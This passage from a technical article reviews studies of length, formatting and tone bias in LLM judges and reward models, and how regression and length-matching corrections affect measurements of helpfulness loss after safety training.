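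Another 25 pairs compared a complete answer with a mechanically truncated copy. The longer answer was better, and all five judges chose it in at least 88% of cases. This result is uninformative for Llama and the Geminis, because a judge that favors length regardless of content would also choose the complete answer. But it rules out a general preference for short answers in Claude Sonnet 4, which chose the longer answer when the extra text added content.

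The same experiment found a larger bias toward formatting, which is often found in longer answers. When two answers had the same content but one used headings, bullet points and other formatting, four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted one, with scores from +0.40 for Llama to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose the formatted answer only 57% of the time on average. Because longer answers are ordinarily more likely to have headings and lists, part of the apparent preference for length may be a preference for formatting. A safety-trained model that answers in two plain sentences would be at a disadvantage both for being brief and for lacking formatting.

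### Twenty-one judges with almost no bias

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, got a very different result. They tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, a collection of 2,391 comparisons between unedited chatbot answers that human experts had already judged. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge.

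Their 21 judges include all five of Soumik's:

| Judge | Bias score on padded pairs (Soumik) | Correlation of length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The two judges that didn't favor padding have the highest correlations in the right-hand column. This reversal is meaningless, because a correlation calculated from 2,391 unrelated pairs typically differs from zero by about 0.02, and all these values are far smaller.

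These correlations are also smaller than they should be. Another study, covered below in the discussion of judges' internals, found that length alone predicts the human verdict on MT-Bench 62% of the time. Norman and colleagues' judges agreed with people on roughly 83% of the comparisons that people didn't call a tie. If people favored the longer answer in those 62% of cases, and a judge's disagreements with people were unrelated to length, the judge would choose the longer answer in 0.62 × 0.83 + 0.38 × 0.17 = 58% of cases. With length recorded only as "longer" or "shorter", that is a correlation of about 0.16, or fifteen times the highest value in Norman and colleagues' study.

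So an unbiased judge would not produce a correlation of zero here. One possible explanation is that the judges disagree with people mainly when people favor the longer answer, which would be a bias toward brevity relative to human taste. Another is that the calculation canceled out any preference for length. Each pair went to the judge in both orders. If the difference in length kept its original sign when the answers were swapped, a preference for length would count as positive in one order and negative in the other. Norman and colleagues caution that they used a single prompt and a single definition, and that their result doesn't mean the bias is gone.

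### Judges of 2024 and judges of 2026

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) points out that CALM, an established benchmark for judges, adds padding only to the worse of two answers. The test can detect a bias towards padding, because a judge with that bias will sometimes switch to the worse answer. But a judge biased against padding will look perfectly robust, because it would have rejected the worse answer anyway.

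They therefore padded the better answer too. The 500 questions came from mathematics and science tests. Both answers to each question reached the correct result, but one was clearer and more coherent. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the padding, following instructions to add relevant but redundant phrases without new information. Every judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore length. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that favored the better answer.

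| Judge | No padding | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86 | 72 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 97 | 95 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 98 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97 | 98 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96 | 97 | 85 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97 | 98 | 87 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98 | 99 | 81 |

Padding either answer made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose it. Its accuracy therefore rose when the better answer was padded, although it was no better at judging quality. Padding barely affected GPT-4o's choices. All five judges from 2026 were less likely to choose an answer when it was padded, and their median accuracy fell from 97% to 85% when the better answer was padded.

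Judges give slightly different verdicts when they see the same prompt twice, so Lukassen and colleagues subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition. After this correction, padding the better answer changed between 10 and 19 verdicts in 100 for the 2026 judges. Padding the worse answer changed at most 3 in 100, so all five judges would have passed under CALM's original design.

Under a strict definition of bias, an edit that preserves facts and logic should not change the average score. By that definition the new judges are also biased, but in the opposite direction, against padding. Many readers would agree with the judges. The better answer was better because it was clearer, and redundant phrases reduce clarity, so some of the verdicts it lost after padding may be fair. Either way, a developer who uses one of these judges has no reason to expect lower scores for answers that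 only drop their filler, and those answers may score higher.

Lukassen and colleagues ran the same test on eight typed decision models, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. Most also penalized padding, though less strongly, with a median fall in accuracy from 99% to 94%. One model, Clef Flash, rewarded padding. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 86% when the worse answer was padded and rose to 97% when the better one was. The direction of the bias can differ even among judges released within weeks of one another.

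### Length inside judges and reward models

Other researchers have looked for the bias in the model's internal calculations. While a language model reads a text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. If a simple classifier can predict length from these numbers, its weights define a direction p in the space of activations, and an experimenter can remove whatever part of an activation h lies along that direction:

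h′ = h − (p · h) p

Here p has length one, and p · h measures how far h extends along p. The model then finishes its calculation with h′ instead of h.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied 41 judges with openly available weights. In each judge, they found a direction in the internal representations that corresponds to length and removed it while the judge was running. Their measure of length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the preference for length went away when they changed the representation. Directions taken from one judge also shifted the scores of another, so different models seem to represent the bias in similar ways.

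Removing the length direction did not make the judges agree with people more often. The bias could still have been harmful, because agreement is an average over many pairs. A judge without the bias stops making errors where the shorter answer was better, but it also loses some correct verdicts that it reached only because it favored the longer answer. These changes can cancel out in the overall average, but not for a model that has started writing shorter answers, because its answer is the shorter one in most comparisons. A high rate of agreement with people is therefore not enough to show that a judge is safe to use for measuring an alignment tax.

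The LLMBar benchmark shows most clearly how badly surface features can mislead a judge. In its adversarial part, the worse answer looks better, and always choosing the shorter answer is correct in 79.9% of pairs. The 50 judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested were right in 45.6% of these pairs, which is worse than chance, although their median accuracy on the easy part was 89%. A small classifier trained on the same judges' activations found the better answer in 84.6% of the adversarial pairs, and in 68.6% after information about length and eight other surface features was removed. The activations thus contained information about quality that the judges' verdicts did not reflect.

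Reward models have gone through the same reversal as judges. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer averaging 171 words, an incorrect answer averaging 184, and a padded version of the correct answer averaging 477. A reward model without length bias should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is short or padded.

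None of the five models passed. The oldest, built on the small language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers had ordinary lengths but usually scored the correct answer higher when it was padded, so it was rewarding the padding. Several newer models instead sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the old preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

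They removed the length direction by the same kind of projection. On RewardBench 2, a test with answers of many kinds and lengths, this reduced the correlation between DeBERTa's rewards and answer length from 0.611 to 0.067. For Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305, because the projection removed a penalty on length instead of a bonus. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

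### Why the audits disagree

Whether Skywork-Llama-8B favors long or short answers depends on the definition. Its rewards rise with length across ordinary answers, yet Fein and colleagues count it among the models that penalize padding. These findings can both be true because longer answers often contain more of the content the model rewards. The same link between length and content led the regression in the previous section's example to mistakenly attribute the effect of lost content to length.

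The studies in fact measure four different things:

- Norman and colleagues measure whether longer answers win more often in ordinary comparisons, whatever the reason.
- Soumik measures whether length decides between two answers that are otherwise equal.
- Lukassen and colleagues measure whether padding can overturn a real difference in clarity.
- Feuer and colleagues measure how much a model loses when its answers shrink and their explanations go too.

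A judge can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. When two answers are equally good, even a slight preference for length is enough to decide the verdict, so Soumik's scores are close to the largest effect length can have. When one answer is plainly better, the same preference may change nothing. The effect on a safety-trained model's win rate will fall between these extremes, depending on how many of its comparisons were close.

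The experiments also used different prompts. Soumik gave judges a minimal prompt, Lukassen and colleagues told them to ignore length, and Feuer and colleagues gave them a list of criteria that included conciseness. Telling judges to ignore length helps somewhat. In an experiment with six judges on four benchmarks, Mukherjee and Sitaram told the judges to ignore length and position, and agreement with people rose from 56.8% to 61.7%. But GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding despite the instruction, and GPT-4o stayed near neutral with or without it. Because Lukassen and colleagues gave every judge the same instruction, their experiment can't show how much of the newer judges' penalty for padding comes from overcorrecting in response to that instruction.

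The size of the length gap also matters. Soumik's longer answers and the padded answers used by Fein and colleagues were both about 2.8 times as long as the shorter ones. In the previous section's invented example, safety training cut answers from 400 tokens to 250, so the longer answers were only 1.6 times as long. If a judge's preference grows with the logarithm of this ratio (an assumption that none of these studies tests), the smaller gap would produce a little under half the effect. Llama 3.3-70B's preference for the padded answers was 22 points above parity, so its preference for answers 1.6 times as long would be about 10 points above parity. That is still larger than many reported losses in helpfulness from safety training, but the estimate applies only when the two answers are otherwise equal.

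Nearly all the recent experiments add words to answers, while safety training that shortens answers removes them, so Reber and colleagues' warning that the direction of an edit matters applies here. GPT-4o-mini heavily penalized compressed answers in 2024, but evidence that judges in 2026 penalize padding doesn't show how they would score an answer that has lost its examples.

### Safety scores have artifacts of their own

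Studies of the tradeoff between safety and helpfulness often use LLM judges to score both. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of language models as safety evaluators, reports that apologetic phrasing and wordiness can sway a judge's verdict about which of two answers is safer. Neither makes an answer safer. For example, instructions for making a weapon are just as dangerous if they begin with an apology.

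Many kinds of safety training teach models to apologize. Suppose the only effects of training are that a model's answers open with an apology and contain less filler. A safety judge that favors apologies would rate the model as safer, and a helpfulness judge that favors length would rate it as less helpful. A chart of the two scores would then show a tradeoff, although the model is neither safer nor less useful than before.

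Length is a poor guide to safety. On pku-safe, a benchmark of safety comparisons, Mukherjee and Sitaram could predict the human verdict from length alone only 51% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Their 50 judges agreed with people in just 60.8% of cases, even after averaging over both orders of the answers. These were openly available models, some of them very small, and stronger judges may do better. But when a judge disagrees with people about safety two times in five, an apology could easily change its verdict.

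Cautious wording can also lower helpfulness scores. When Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before correct answers, the accuracy of five reward models dropped by 22.6% on average. A model that learned to hedge in safety training would lose reward in the same way, even if its answers remained correct, though InstructGPT's reward model favored hedging. Tone matters even more. When Lukassen and colleagues used versions of the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the median accuracy of the 2026 judges fell from 97% to 30%. An apology is much milder than those rewrites, and their experiment didn't test one. Still, correcting for length alone would leave all such effects in place.

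A test similar to the padding test can correct for this. An experimenter can add the safety-trained model's stock apology to the old model's answers and have the safety judge score them again. Any gain in the safety score comes from the apology, and the experimenter can subtract it from the reported improvement before plotting the tradeoff.

### Which reported losses are most exposed

The judge that produced a score matters more than the year the paper appeared. The table is based on the assumption that safety training made the answers shorter but no worse.

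| Judge or reward model | Reaction to length in these experiments | Likely effect on the reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, the DeBERTa reward model | Rewards padding | Too large |
| Llama 3.3-70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prefers the padded one of two equal answers | Too large, above all in close comparisons |
| GPT-4 of 2023, GPT-4o-mini | Leans toward length more than people do (GPT-4); heavily penalizes compression (GPT-4o-mini) | Probably too large |
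| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | Close to neutral on padding | Little distortion from filler |
| The five LLM judges of 2026 in Lukassen and colleagues' experiment, several newer reward models | Penalizes padding | Possibly too small |

Newer judges are not consistently less biased toward length. Padding an answer barely changes the score from GPT-4o, released in May 2024, but it raises the score from Gemini 2.5 Pro, released ten months later, among the most of any judge. A 2026 paper that used Llama 3.3-70B to save money is more exposed to this bias than a 2024 paper that used GPT-4o.

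The most doubtful estimates are raw win rates from the first three rows, especially when the reference answers were long, the prompt didn't mention length and the two versions of the model were close in quality. On benchmarks of that period, just asking a model to be concise or verbose could change its win rate. Scores for single answers, like the 1-to-4 grades that Yuan and colleagues collected, may be less exposed because the judge isn't comparing the answer with a longer one. But none of the experiments on judges described here tested that directly, and the reward models that Fein and colleagues examined react to length even though they score answers one at a time.

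The newest judges could instead hide a real tradeoff. If safety training removes both filler and some useful advice from a model's answers, a judge that dislikes filler may reward its removal enough to offset the lost advice. A developer would then see an unchanged win rate and conclude that the training had not made the model less helpful.

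## Correcting scores for length by regression and matching

Editing answers one by one is slow, and most published comparisons use unedited answers, so researchers have looked for ways to correct the scores afterwards. One is to estimate by regression how the score varies with length, then subtract the estimated effect. Another is to compare each answer only with a reference answer of similar length.

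### The length-controlled win rate

The best-known length correction was made for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions typical of what people ask a chatbot. GPT-4 Turbo writes the reference answers and also judges, estimating the probability that the tested model's answer is better than the reference. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The benchmark's developers at first ignored length because people in their data had a similar preference for long answers. Then AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, and models could rank higher by writing longer answers. Dubois and colleagues asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference answers.

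They predict the judge's verdicts with a logistic regression:

P(win) = logistic[(θₘ − θ₀) + φ × tanh(Δ/σ) + (ψₘ − ψ₀) × γₓ]

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a probability, and zero into 50%. The subscript m stands for the tested model and 0 for the reference model. The sum in brackets has three terms:

- **Model:** θₘ − θ₀ is the difference in general strength.
- **Length:** Δ is how much longer the tested answer is than the reference, and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across all instructions. φ measures how strongly the gap affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out towards −1 and 1, so a very large gap counts for little more than a large one.
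- **Instruction:** γₓ is how hard instruction x is for the reference model, and ψₘ − ψ₀ is how much that difficulty matters in this comparison.

Suppose a model answers a question in 250 tokens and the reference answer has 400. The gap is −150 tokens, and σ is also 150. With invented values of −0.3 for the model term, 0.6 for φ and 0.1 for the instruction term, the sum is

−0.3 + 0.6 × tanh(−1) + 0.1 = −0.3 − 0.457 + 0.1 = −0.657

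which gives a 34% chance of winning. To correct for length, one sets the length term to zero. That leaves −0.2, or 45%. The short answer cost the model 11 points on this question. Cutting it by another 150 tokens would cost less than 3 more, because tanh(−2) is only −0.96.

The length-controlled win rate is the average of these corrected probabilities over all 805 instructions. In mediation analysis terms, it estimates the controlled direct effect at equal length. Like an ordinary win rate, it is 50% when a model is compared with itself, and swapping the two models changes 70% to 30%.

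Dubois and colleagues first fit the regression to all models together, with ψₘ − ψ₀ fixed at one, to estimate the difficulty of each instruction. They then keep those difficulties and fit θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so that adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores. With 128 models, the method estimates 1,189 parameters from 103,040 verdicts. They use cross-validation and a penalty on large coefficients to limit overfitting.

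Each model has its own φ, so the correction doesn't depend on the judge rewarding length. If a judge penalizes long answers, as several judges from 2026 do when answers are padded, φ can be negative, and the correction then lowers the scores of short answers. But when a developer compares a model before and after safety training, the length effect is estimated separately for each version, and an error in either estimate changes the size of the apparent tax.

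The regression has no term for an answer's content, so φ can include part of the reward for content, as the slope did in the earlier example of the ten lost points.

### The same model, told to be brief

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues ran models on the benchmark with three prompts: the standard one, one asking for as much detail as possible, and one asking the model to be as concise as possible while keeping all necessary information. The reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, scores 50.0% with the standard prompt by definition. It scored 64.3% when asked for detail and 22.9% when asked to be concise.

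Asking the model to be brief therefore lowered its score by 27.1 points without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. None of the drop can be capability loss, because the model could still write all the longer answers. If safety training did nothing except make a model this brief, a paper that reported only raw win rates could present the result as a severe alignment tax.

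After the correction, the concise answers scored 41.9% and the detailed ones 51.6%. The drop for concise answers shrank from 27.1 points to 8.1, about 30% of its original size.

The remaining 8 points have several possible explanations. The concise answers may have left out something useful, since the prompt asked the model to keep what was necessary, and a worked example can help without being necessary. They probably also had fewer headings and lists, which many judges reward and the regression does not control for. Or the correction may have been too small, because a model told to be brief writes few long answers from which to estimate the effect of length.

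The 19 points that disappeared were not necessarily all bias, because the regression also attributes to length the effect of any useful material lost with the missing words. The test shows that the corrected score is less sensitive to a request for brevity, but it can't show how sensitive the score should be, because nobody checked what the concise answers had left out.

The figure of 30% also applies to only one model. The same test on five others gave very different results:

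| Model | Raw win rate, standard → concise | Drop | Corrected win rate, standard → concise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 → 22.9 | 27.1 | 50.0 → 41.9 | 8.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3 → 13.7 | 4.6 | 23.7 → 23.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8 → 9.4 | 6.4 | 30.2 → 21.6 | 8.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7 → 9.2 | 6.5 | 25.3 → 18.2 | 7.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2 → 7.4 | 1.8 | 19.3 → 15.8 | 3.5 |
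| Alpaca 7B | 2.6 → 2.0 | 0.6 | 5.9 → 4.5 | 1.4 |

For the last four models, the drop is larger after the correction than before. This is partly because a model that wins 9% of its comparisons has few points left to lose, and the correction moves it to a range where it can lose more. Measuring the drop in log-odds, the scale the regression uses, avoids this problem. On that scale, roughly 11% of the drop remains for Mixtral, 27% for GPT-4 Turbo, about 70 to 75% for Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4, and all of it for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca. A developer can't assume that the correction will remove any fixed share of a drop caused by brevity.

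### Agreement with human votes

A correction that makes scores less sensitive to length could also make them less accurate, so Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's human votes. The correlation was 0.94 before the correction and 0.98 after it. With so few models, the evidence that the correction improved agreement is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

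Models with short answers gained the most. GPT-4 from June 2023, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the reference model's 2,049, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. A Mistral model that the company Snorkel had tuned with DPO, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost 8 places. Dubois and colleagues think that developers of open models may have exploited the judge's preference for length.

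The higher correlation suggests that the judge rewarded length more than Chatbot Arena's voters did. Chatbot Arena's own analysis later found that those voters also favor longer answers, so the higher correlation doesn't show that the corrected scores are free of length bias. Ranking unrelated models is also easier than measuring a small change in one model, because a method can put 38 models in nearly the right order even if its score for each is several points off.

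### Short answers that always lose

Dubois and colleagues found a way to game their own method. It is to keep the answers that are clearly better than the reference and about as long, and cut all the others to a few characters. The cut answers lose, but because the model still wins when its answers are about as long as the reference, the regression attributes the losses to length. When they did this to answers from GPT-4, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected one was 25.9%.

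Their remedy is a weak penalty on φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model term first and to length only afterwards. The penalty reduced the cheater's score to 12.2%, still 8.5 points above its raw win rate, and had almost no effect on honest models.

Refusals can produce the same pattern without any intent to cheat, because they are often short and usually lose. In the earlier example, a safety-trained model refuses 20 of 100 prompts, loses all 20, and wins 40 of the other 80, for a raw win rate of 40%. Suppose its other answers are exactly as long as the 400-token references and its refusals are 30 tokens long. The length gap is then 0 tokens for 80 prompts and −370 for 20. The standard deviation is 148, so the length feature is 0 for the answers and tanh(−2.5) = −0.99 for the refusals. Without a penalty, and leaving out the instruction term, the regression fits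 these results best with a model term of zero and a very large φ. Setting the length term to zero then gives a corrected win rate of 50%, as if the model had refused nothing.

The penalty on φ would reduce this error but not remove it, which is one more reason to count refusals separately.

Dubois and colleagues also tried two simpler corrections that others had proposed. The **length-balanced** win rate stratifies the prompts by whether the tested model's answer is longer or shorter than the reference, then averages the two groups' win rates. The **length-normalized** win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

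| Score | Points gained by cutting answers | Variation across the three prompts | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |

Stratification is unreliable when one group is small. Suppose a model writes the shorter answer on 95 prompts and wins 30% of them, and writes the longer answer on 5 and wins 4. Its length-balanced win rate is (30 + 80)/2 = 55%, although it won only about a third of all comparisons. One more loss among those 5 prompts would lower that score by 10 points. Normalization is harder to exploit, but two models' normalized scores against each other need not add up to 100%, as win rates would.

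### When a model never writes at the right length

Small groups like the one in that example are a general problem, because estimating how a model would do at the reference length requires some answers of about that length. Statisticians call this requirement positivity. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, point out that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether it is met.

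The regression can't separate length from quality when a model's answers are all shorter than the reference by nearly the same amount. Suppose every answer from a safety-trained model is about 150 tokens shorter, give or take 10. Dividing −150 by a standard deviation of 10 gives −15, and tanh(−15) is almost exactly −1. The length feature is therefore about −1 on every prompt, so the regression can only estimate the model term minus φ. If that difference is −0.4, the model may be weaker than the reference (model term −0.4, φ = 0), with a corrected win rate of 40%, or it may be equally good but briefer (model term 0, φ = 0.4), with a corrected win rate of 50%. Both explanations fit the verdicts equally well. The penalty on φ favors the first by convention, not because of evidence about the model.

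D'Oosterlinck and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 20 ways. One version, trained to imitate a stronger model's answers, wrote 1,883 more characters per answer than before fine-tuning. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 7.0 points, the second-largest gain of the 20. On MixEval-Hard, which uses questions with known answers, its best checkpoint gained only 2.5 points on one set of questions and 5.1 on another, and other versions did better on both. They suspect that the length correction was unreliable for this version because too few of its answers were near the reference length. They didn't test this, and the results could also differ because the two benchmarks measure different things.

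Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) give a clearer example in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, though they collected the data for another purpose. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer AlpacaEval's instructions five times, each time within a different length range, and scored these answers against the model's ordinary ones, which average 364 words.

| Average length in words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
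|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

Up to 708 words, the correction works much as intended, narrowing the range of win rates from 50 points to about 10. Between 708 and 913 words, the raw win rate falls by 4 points and the corrected one by 18. The longer answers may really be worse, because a model that must fill 900 words will ramble. But they also average two and a half times the length of the reference answers, so the regression has very few pairs of similar length to fit, and the corrected win rate of 36.2% may be largely extrapolation.

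D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting such a model for shorter or longer answers to fill the gap. A developer can do the same with both versions of a safety-trained model. It's worth first counting how many answers from each version come close to the reference length, since a corrected score based on only a handful is very unreliable.

### Was there a right length?

Correcting every answer to the reference length assumes that the reference length is sensible. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a paper from Meta and New York University, disputes this. A question about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the user is reading on a phone or preparing an article. If the prompt doesn't specify a length, no correction can recover the right one from the scores.

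The paper also shows that length instructions still affect the corrected score. A version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to obey word limits had a length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%, depending on how tight the limits were. This variation is a problem for anyone who wants one number per model, but it doesn't prove that the correction failed. Answers under a very tight limit leave things out, so their score should fall.

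The paper's alternative is to put a word limit in the prompt. For each AlpacaEval instruction, the limit is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, which also serves as the reference answer. An answer over the limit loses automatically, and the judge compares the rest as usual. GPT-4 Turbo (the April 2024 version) exceeded the limit 49% of the time and won 29% of its comparisons, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct exceeded it 10% of the time and won 39%. On ordinary AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo's length-corrected score was 55%, against 34% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Scores on the new benchmark therefore depend partly on how well a model follows word limits, which is a separate skill, so a model could lose points after safety training for reasons unrelated to safety or usefulness.

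The same paper contains a small, relevant example in which training changed the weights and shortened the answers. With standard DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a raw win rate of 25.8% and answers averaging 308 words. With word limits added to training, it had a raw win rate of 22.7% and answers averaging 285 words. Correcting for length removed this three-point loss, giving 26.3% for standard DPO and 26.5% for training with word limits. For Llama-2-70B-Chat, training with word limits produced longer answers than standard DPO did, and it raised the raw win rate from 12.6% to 12.9% but lowered the corrected one from 23.3% to 20.5%.

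### Overcorrection

Hu and colleagues make the more basic objection that judges mostly reward the information in a long answer rather than its length. If they are right, correcting for length also removes credit for that information.

They divide an answer's quality into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by its conditional entropy. Roughly, entropy is high when text is varied and hard to predict, and it usually grows with length.

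To test the first part, they told GPT-4 Turbo to write answers that were biased, illogical, inconsistent, toxic or full of loosely related detail, while keeping the entropy close to that of its ordinary answers. All of these versions had win rates well below 50%. Pasting the same answer three times in a row also lowered the win rate, although it tripled the length. For the second part, they asked for concise or detailed answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones, and their entropy followed the same order.

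The triple copy shows that this judge doesn't always reward length, but it is a weak test of length bias because anyone would notice the repetition. Entropy doesn't measure usefulness, since three paragraphs of tangents can be as varied and unpredictable as three paragraphs of good advice. The experiment supports the claim that longer answers often win because they say more, but it doesn't show how much of the extra material a user would want.

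Hu and colleagues therefore collected human judgments from 25 professionals and researchers who knew language models well. Five of them judged each batch of about 100 pairs. The table shows the results for concise answers from three models and for detailed answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The first three columns of figures compare these answers with GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers, and the last two compare them with GPT-4 Turbo answers from the same range of lengths.

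| Answers | People | Raw judge | Corrected judge | People, matched length | Judge, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Llama-3-70B, concise | 5.7 | 11.1 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, concise | 9.2 | 13.2 | 31.0 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |

People preferred the concise GPT-4 Turbo answers only 10.81% of the time. The raw judge scored them at 15.96%, so it penalized brevity less than people did. The correction raised the score to 35.16%, 24 points above the human figure, which made the judge much worse at predicting what people choose.

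The length-controlled win rate estimates the result of a comparison at equal length, which is not the comparison people make when they see a short answer beside a long one. The human figure at matched length is closer to the right standard. For GPT-4 Turbo it is 29.6%, less than 6 points below the corrected score. Most of the apparent overcorrection for this model comes from comparing the corrected score with human judgments of answers that differ in length.

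This defense doesn't work for the other two models. At matched length, people preferred Llama's concise answers 7% of the time and Qwen's 9%, while the corrected scores were 26% and 31%. Either the correction raises these models' scores by around 20 percentage points too much, or the matching was too loose to make the lengths equal.

### Matching instead of modeling

Hu and colleagues' matched benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five reference answers to each instruction, written by GPT-4 Turbo, one in each length band: 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. The benchmark compares the tested model's answer with the reference from the same band, so it doesn't need a formula for the effect of length. In all nine comparisons with people at matched length, the judge's result was within 1.2 points of the human result.

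The bands are so wide that a 40-word answer and a 190-word answer fall into the same one. References in the shortest band average 146 words. The concise answers were probably shorter than that, because they did worse against ordinary GPT-4 Turbo answers than the short references did (16.0% versus 20.7%). This difference in length may be why GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers won less than 30% against references the same model wrote. Narrower bands would help, but each would need its own set of references.

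A model that must hit a word count may also write worse than one that stops when it has finished. If the reference answers in a length band are padded or cut short, the tested model looks better than it is. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that GPT-4 Turbo both writes the references and judges the answers.

For studies of safety training, matching has one clear advantage over regression. Matching would compare a 30-token refusal of a harmless question with a helpful reference answer of up to 200 words, and the refusal would lose, as it should. Regression can attribute that loss to the refusal's brevity and remove the penalty from the score.

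Hu and colleagues also used their benchmark to check a gain from training, the opposite of an alignment tax. DPO made the answers of three TÜLU 2 models about 40% longer and raised their raw win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points. Against length-matched references, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, between a sixth and a third smaller. The comparison is approximate because the two benchmarks use different reference answers.

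### Style control at Chatbot Arena

Regression can correct human votes too, such as those at Chatbot Arena. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a score for each model, so that the difference between two scores gives the probability that one beats the other. In August 2024, the group that ran the site added style to this calculation. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the formula becomes

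P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

β is a model's score, z lists the differences in style between the two answers, and γ contains the weight of each difference. The features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each difference is relative to the total, so length enters as (length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B), which LMSYS then normalizes. A gap of 20 tokens hardly matters between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but it matters a lot between answers of 20 and 40.

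Length had the largest weight, 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit advantage on the normalized length scale raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. With style held equal, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

When LMSYS fitted the formula without length, the weight of lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Longer answers contain more lists, so the weight of lists then included part of the effect of length. The weight of length can likewise include part of the effect of content. LMSYS calls the analysis observational and notes that a worked explanation of a reasoning problem, for example, makes an answer both longer and better.

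Unlike length-controlled AlpacaEval, style control uses the same weights for every model. This eases the positivity problem, because the effect of length for a model that always writes long answers can be estimated from the other models. But it assumes that an extra hundred tokens have the same effect for every model. If safety training removes only filler from one model and useful advice from another, a shared weight will be wrong for at least one of them.

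LMSYS mentions that the formula could also include a feature for words typical of refusals. Anyone measuring an alignment tax should leave that feature out, because correcting for it would remove the penalty for over-refusal from the score.

The method is still in use. The site is now called Arena, and its *FAQ* gives style control as a reason for choosing the Bradley–Terry model. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added terms for two more biases in May 2026, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

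According to the changelog, Arena noticed in August 2025 that style affects votes differently when models search the web than in ordinary chat. It therefore went back to uncorrected scores as the default for its search leaderboard while it studied the difference.

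## Comparing the same model with and without safety training

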